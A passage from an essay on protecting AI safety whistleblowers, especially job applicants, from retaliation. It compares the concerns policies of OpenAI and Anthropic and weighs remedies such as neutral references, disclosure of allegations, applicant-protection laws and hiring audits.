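The labs could fill some of these gaps themselves. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) bans "any adverse action" against someone for raising a concern in good faith. Its examples include dismissal, demotion, harassment and deliberate isolation. The policy doesn't mention references or rehiring, but its general wording could cover both.

The policy applies to people who work for OpenAI or provide services to it, so it doesn't clearly protect a former employee from a hostile reference. An appendix extends protection to former employees and job applicants where EU law requires it. The policy's safety section covers concerns about OpenAI's own technology, so it would not cover Dana's complaint about Lab A.

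OpenAI's *Equal Employment Opportunity and Affirmative Action Policy* already bans retaliation against employees and applicants who have complained about discrimination. Extending this ban to protect applicants who have lawfully raised safety concerns elsewhere would not be a large step.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing models safely, and is written mainly for employees and board members. AIWI points out that it isn't a complete whistleblowing policy and that Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies, so outsiders can't fully check how the company treats references or former employees. The published policy wouldn't cover a complaint about another lab's safety tests, because the complaint wouldn't concern a violation of Anthropic's rules.

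AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier companies. That seems a fair judgment of the text, but the text can't show whether managers follow it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers nine months after publishing the policy, and outsiders still can't tell whether the company broke its promise.

The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic openly supported SB 53, according to Transformer.

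### Possible remedies

Employers could agree to give neutral references, which confirm only a person's job title and dates of employment. This would protect Dana from a resentful manager, but employers would lose useful information about everyone else. In the earlier example of a fair referee, a favorable reference raised the chance that a candidate was good from 80 to 88 percent. If Lab B fills 20 jobs with people such a referee recommends, it can expect 17 or 18 good hires. Without references it can expect 16, which is a real loss for a lab that depends on a few excellent people.

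Neutral references would also hurt critics whose managers admired them, and they might lead employers to make more backchannel calls, which are harder for a candidate to challenge.

A narrower rule would keep opinions about a candidate's skill confidential but require the employer to tell her about any serious factual allegation before rejecting her. If someone told Lab B that Dana had leaked secrets, she could then deny it or explain. Some referees would say less as a result, but that seems acceptable when one false accusation could end a researcher's career. However, managers could evade the rule by claiming they rejected the candidate for another reason.

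A law protecting job applicants would deal more directly with a lab that decides on its own not to hire someone. Since 2018, a British rule has barred most National Health Service employers from rejecting applicants because they appear to have blown the whistle. A version for AI could protect lawful safety complaints made at any earlier job while still letting labs reject people who had leaked secrets without justification. Even supporters of stronger whistleblower laws have paid little attention to applicants. Wilson and colleagues list seven requirements for an ideal AI whistleblower law, which would cover contractors, unpaid advisers and interns, but not people applying to a different lab.

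Labs could reasonably object that a rejected critic might sue even if she had interviewed badly, and that they would have to spend money on a defense. A lab could limit this risk by recording its reasons for each rejection at the time, as large employers often do anyway. The rule would also need to define which complaints it protects. Covering every angry post about a former employer would go too far, but a rule limited to reports of illegal conduct would leave out many of the risks that worry safety researchers most.

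None of this helps much if nobody can find out why a candidate was rejected. Labs could be required to keep interview notes for several years and to record whom they contacted about a candidate. An outside auditor could then compare offers to critics with offers to similar applicants across all the labs. The auditor would need 58 applications from critics, each from a different person, to detect a fall in the offer rate from 60 to 40 percent. If critics made 20 such applications a year in total, collecting enough would take about three years.

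The auditor would first have to compile a list of critics, and if the list leaked, it could cause the blacklisting that the audit was meant to detect. Listing only people who had criticized a lab in public would reduce that risk, but the audit would then miss everyone who had complained only to a manager.
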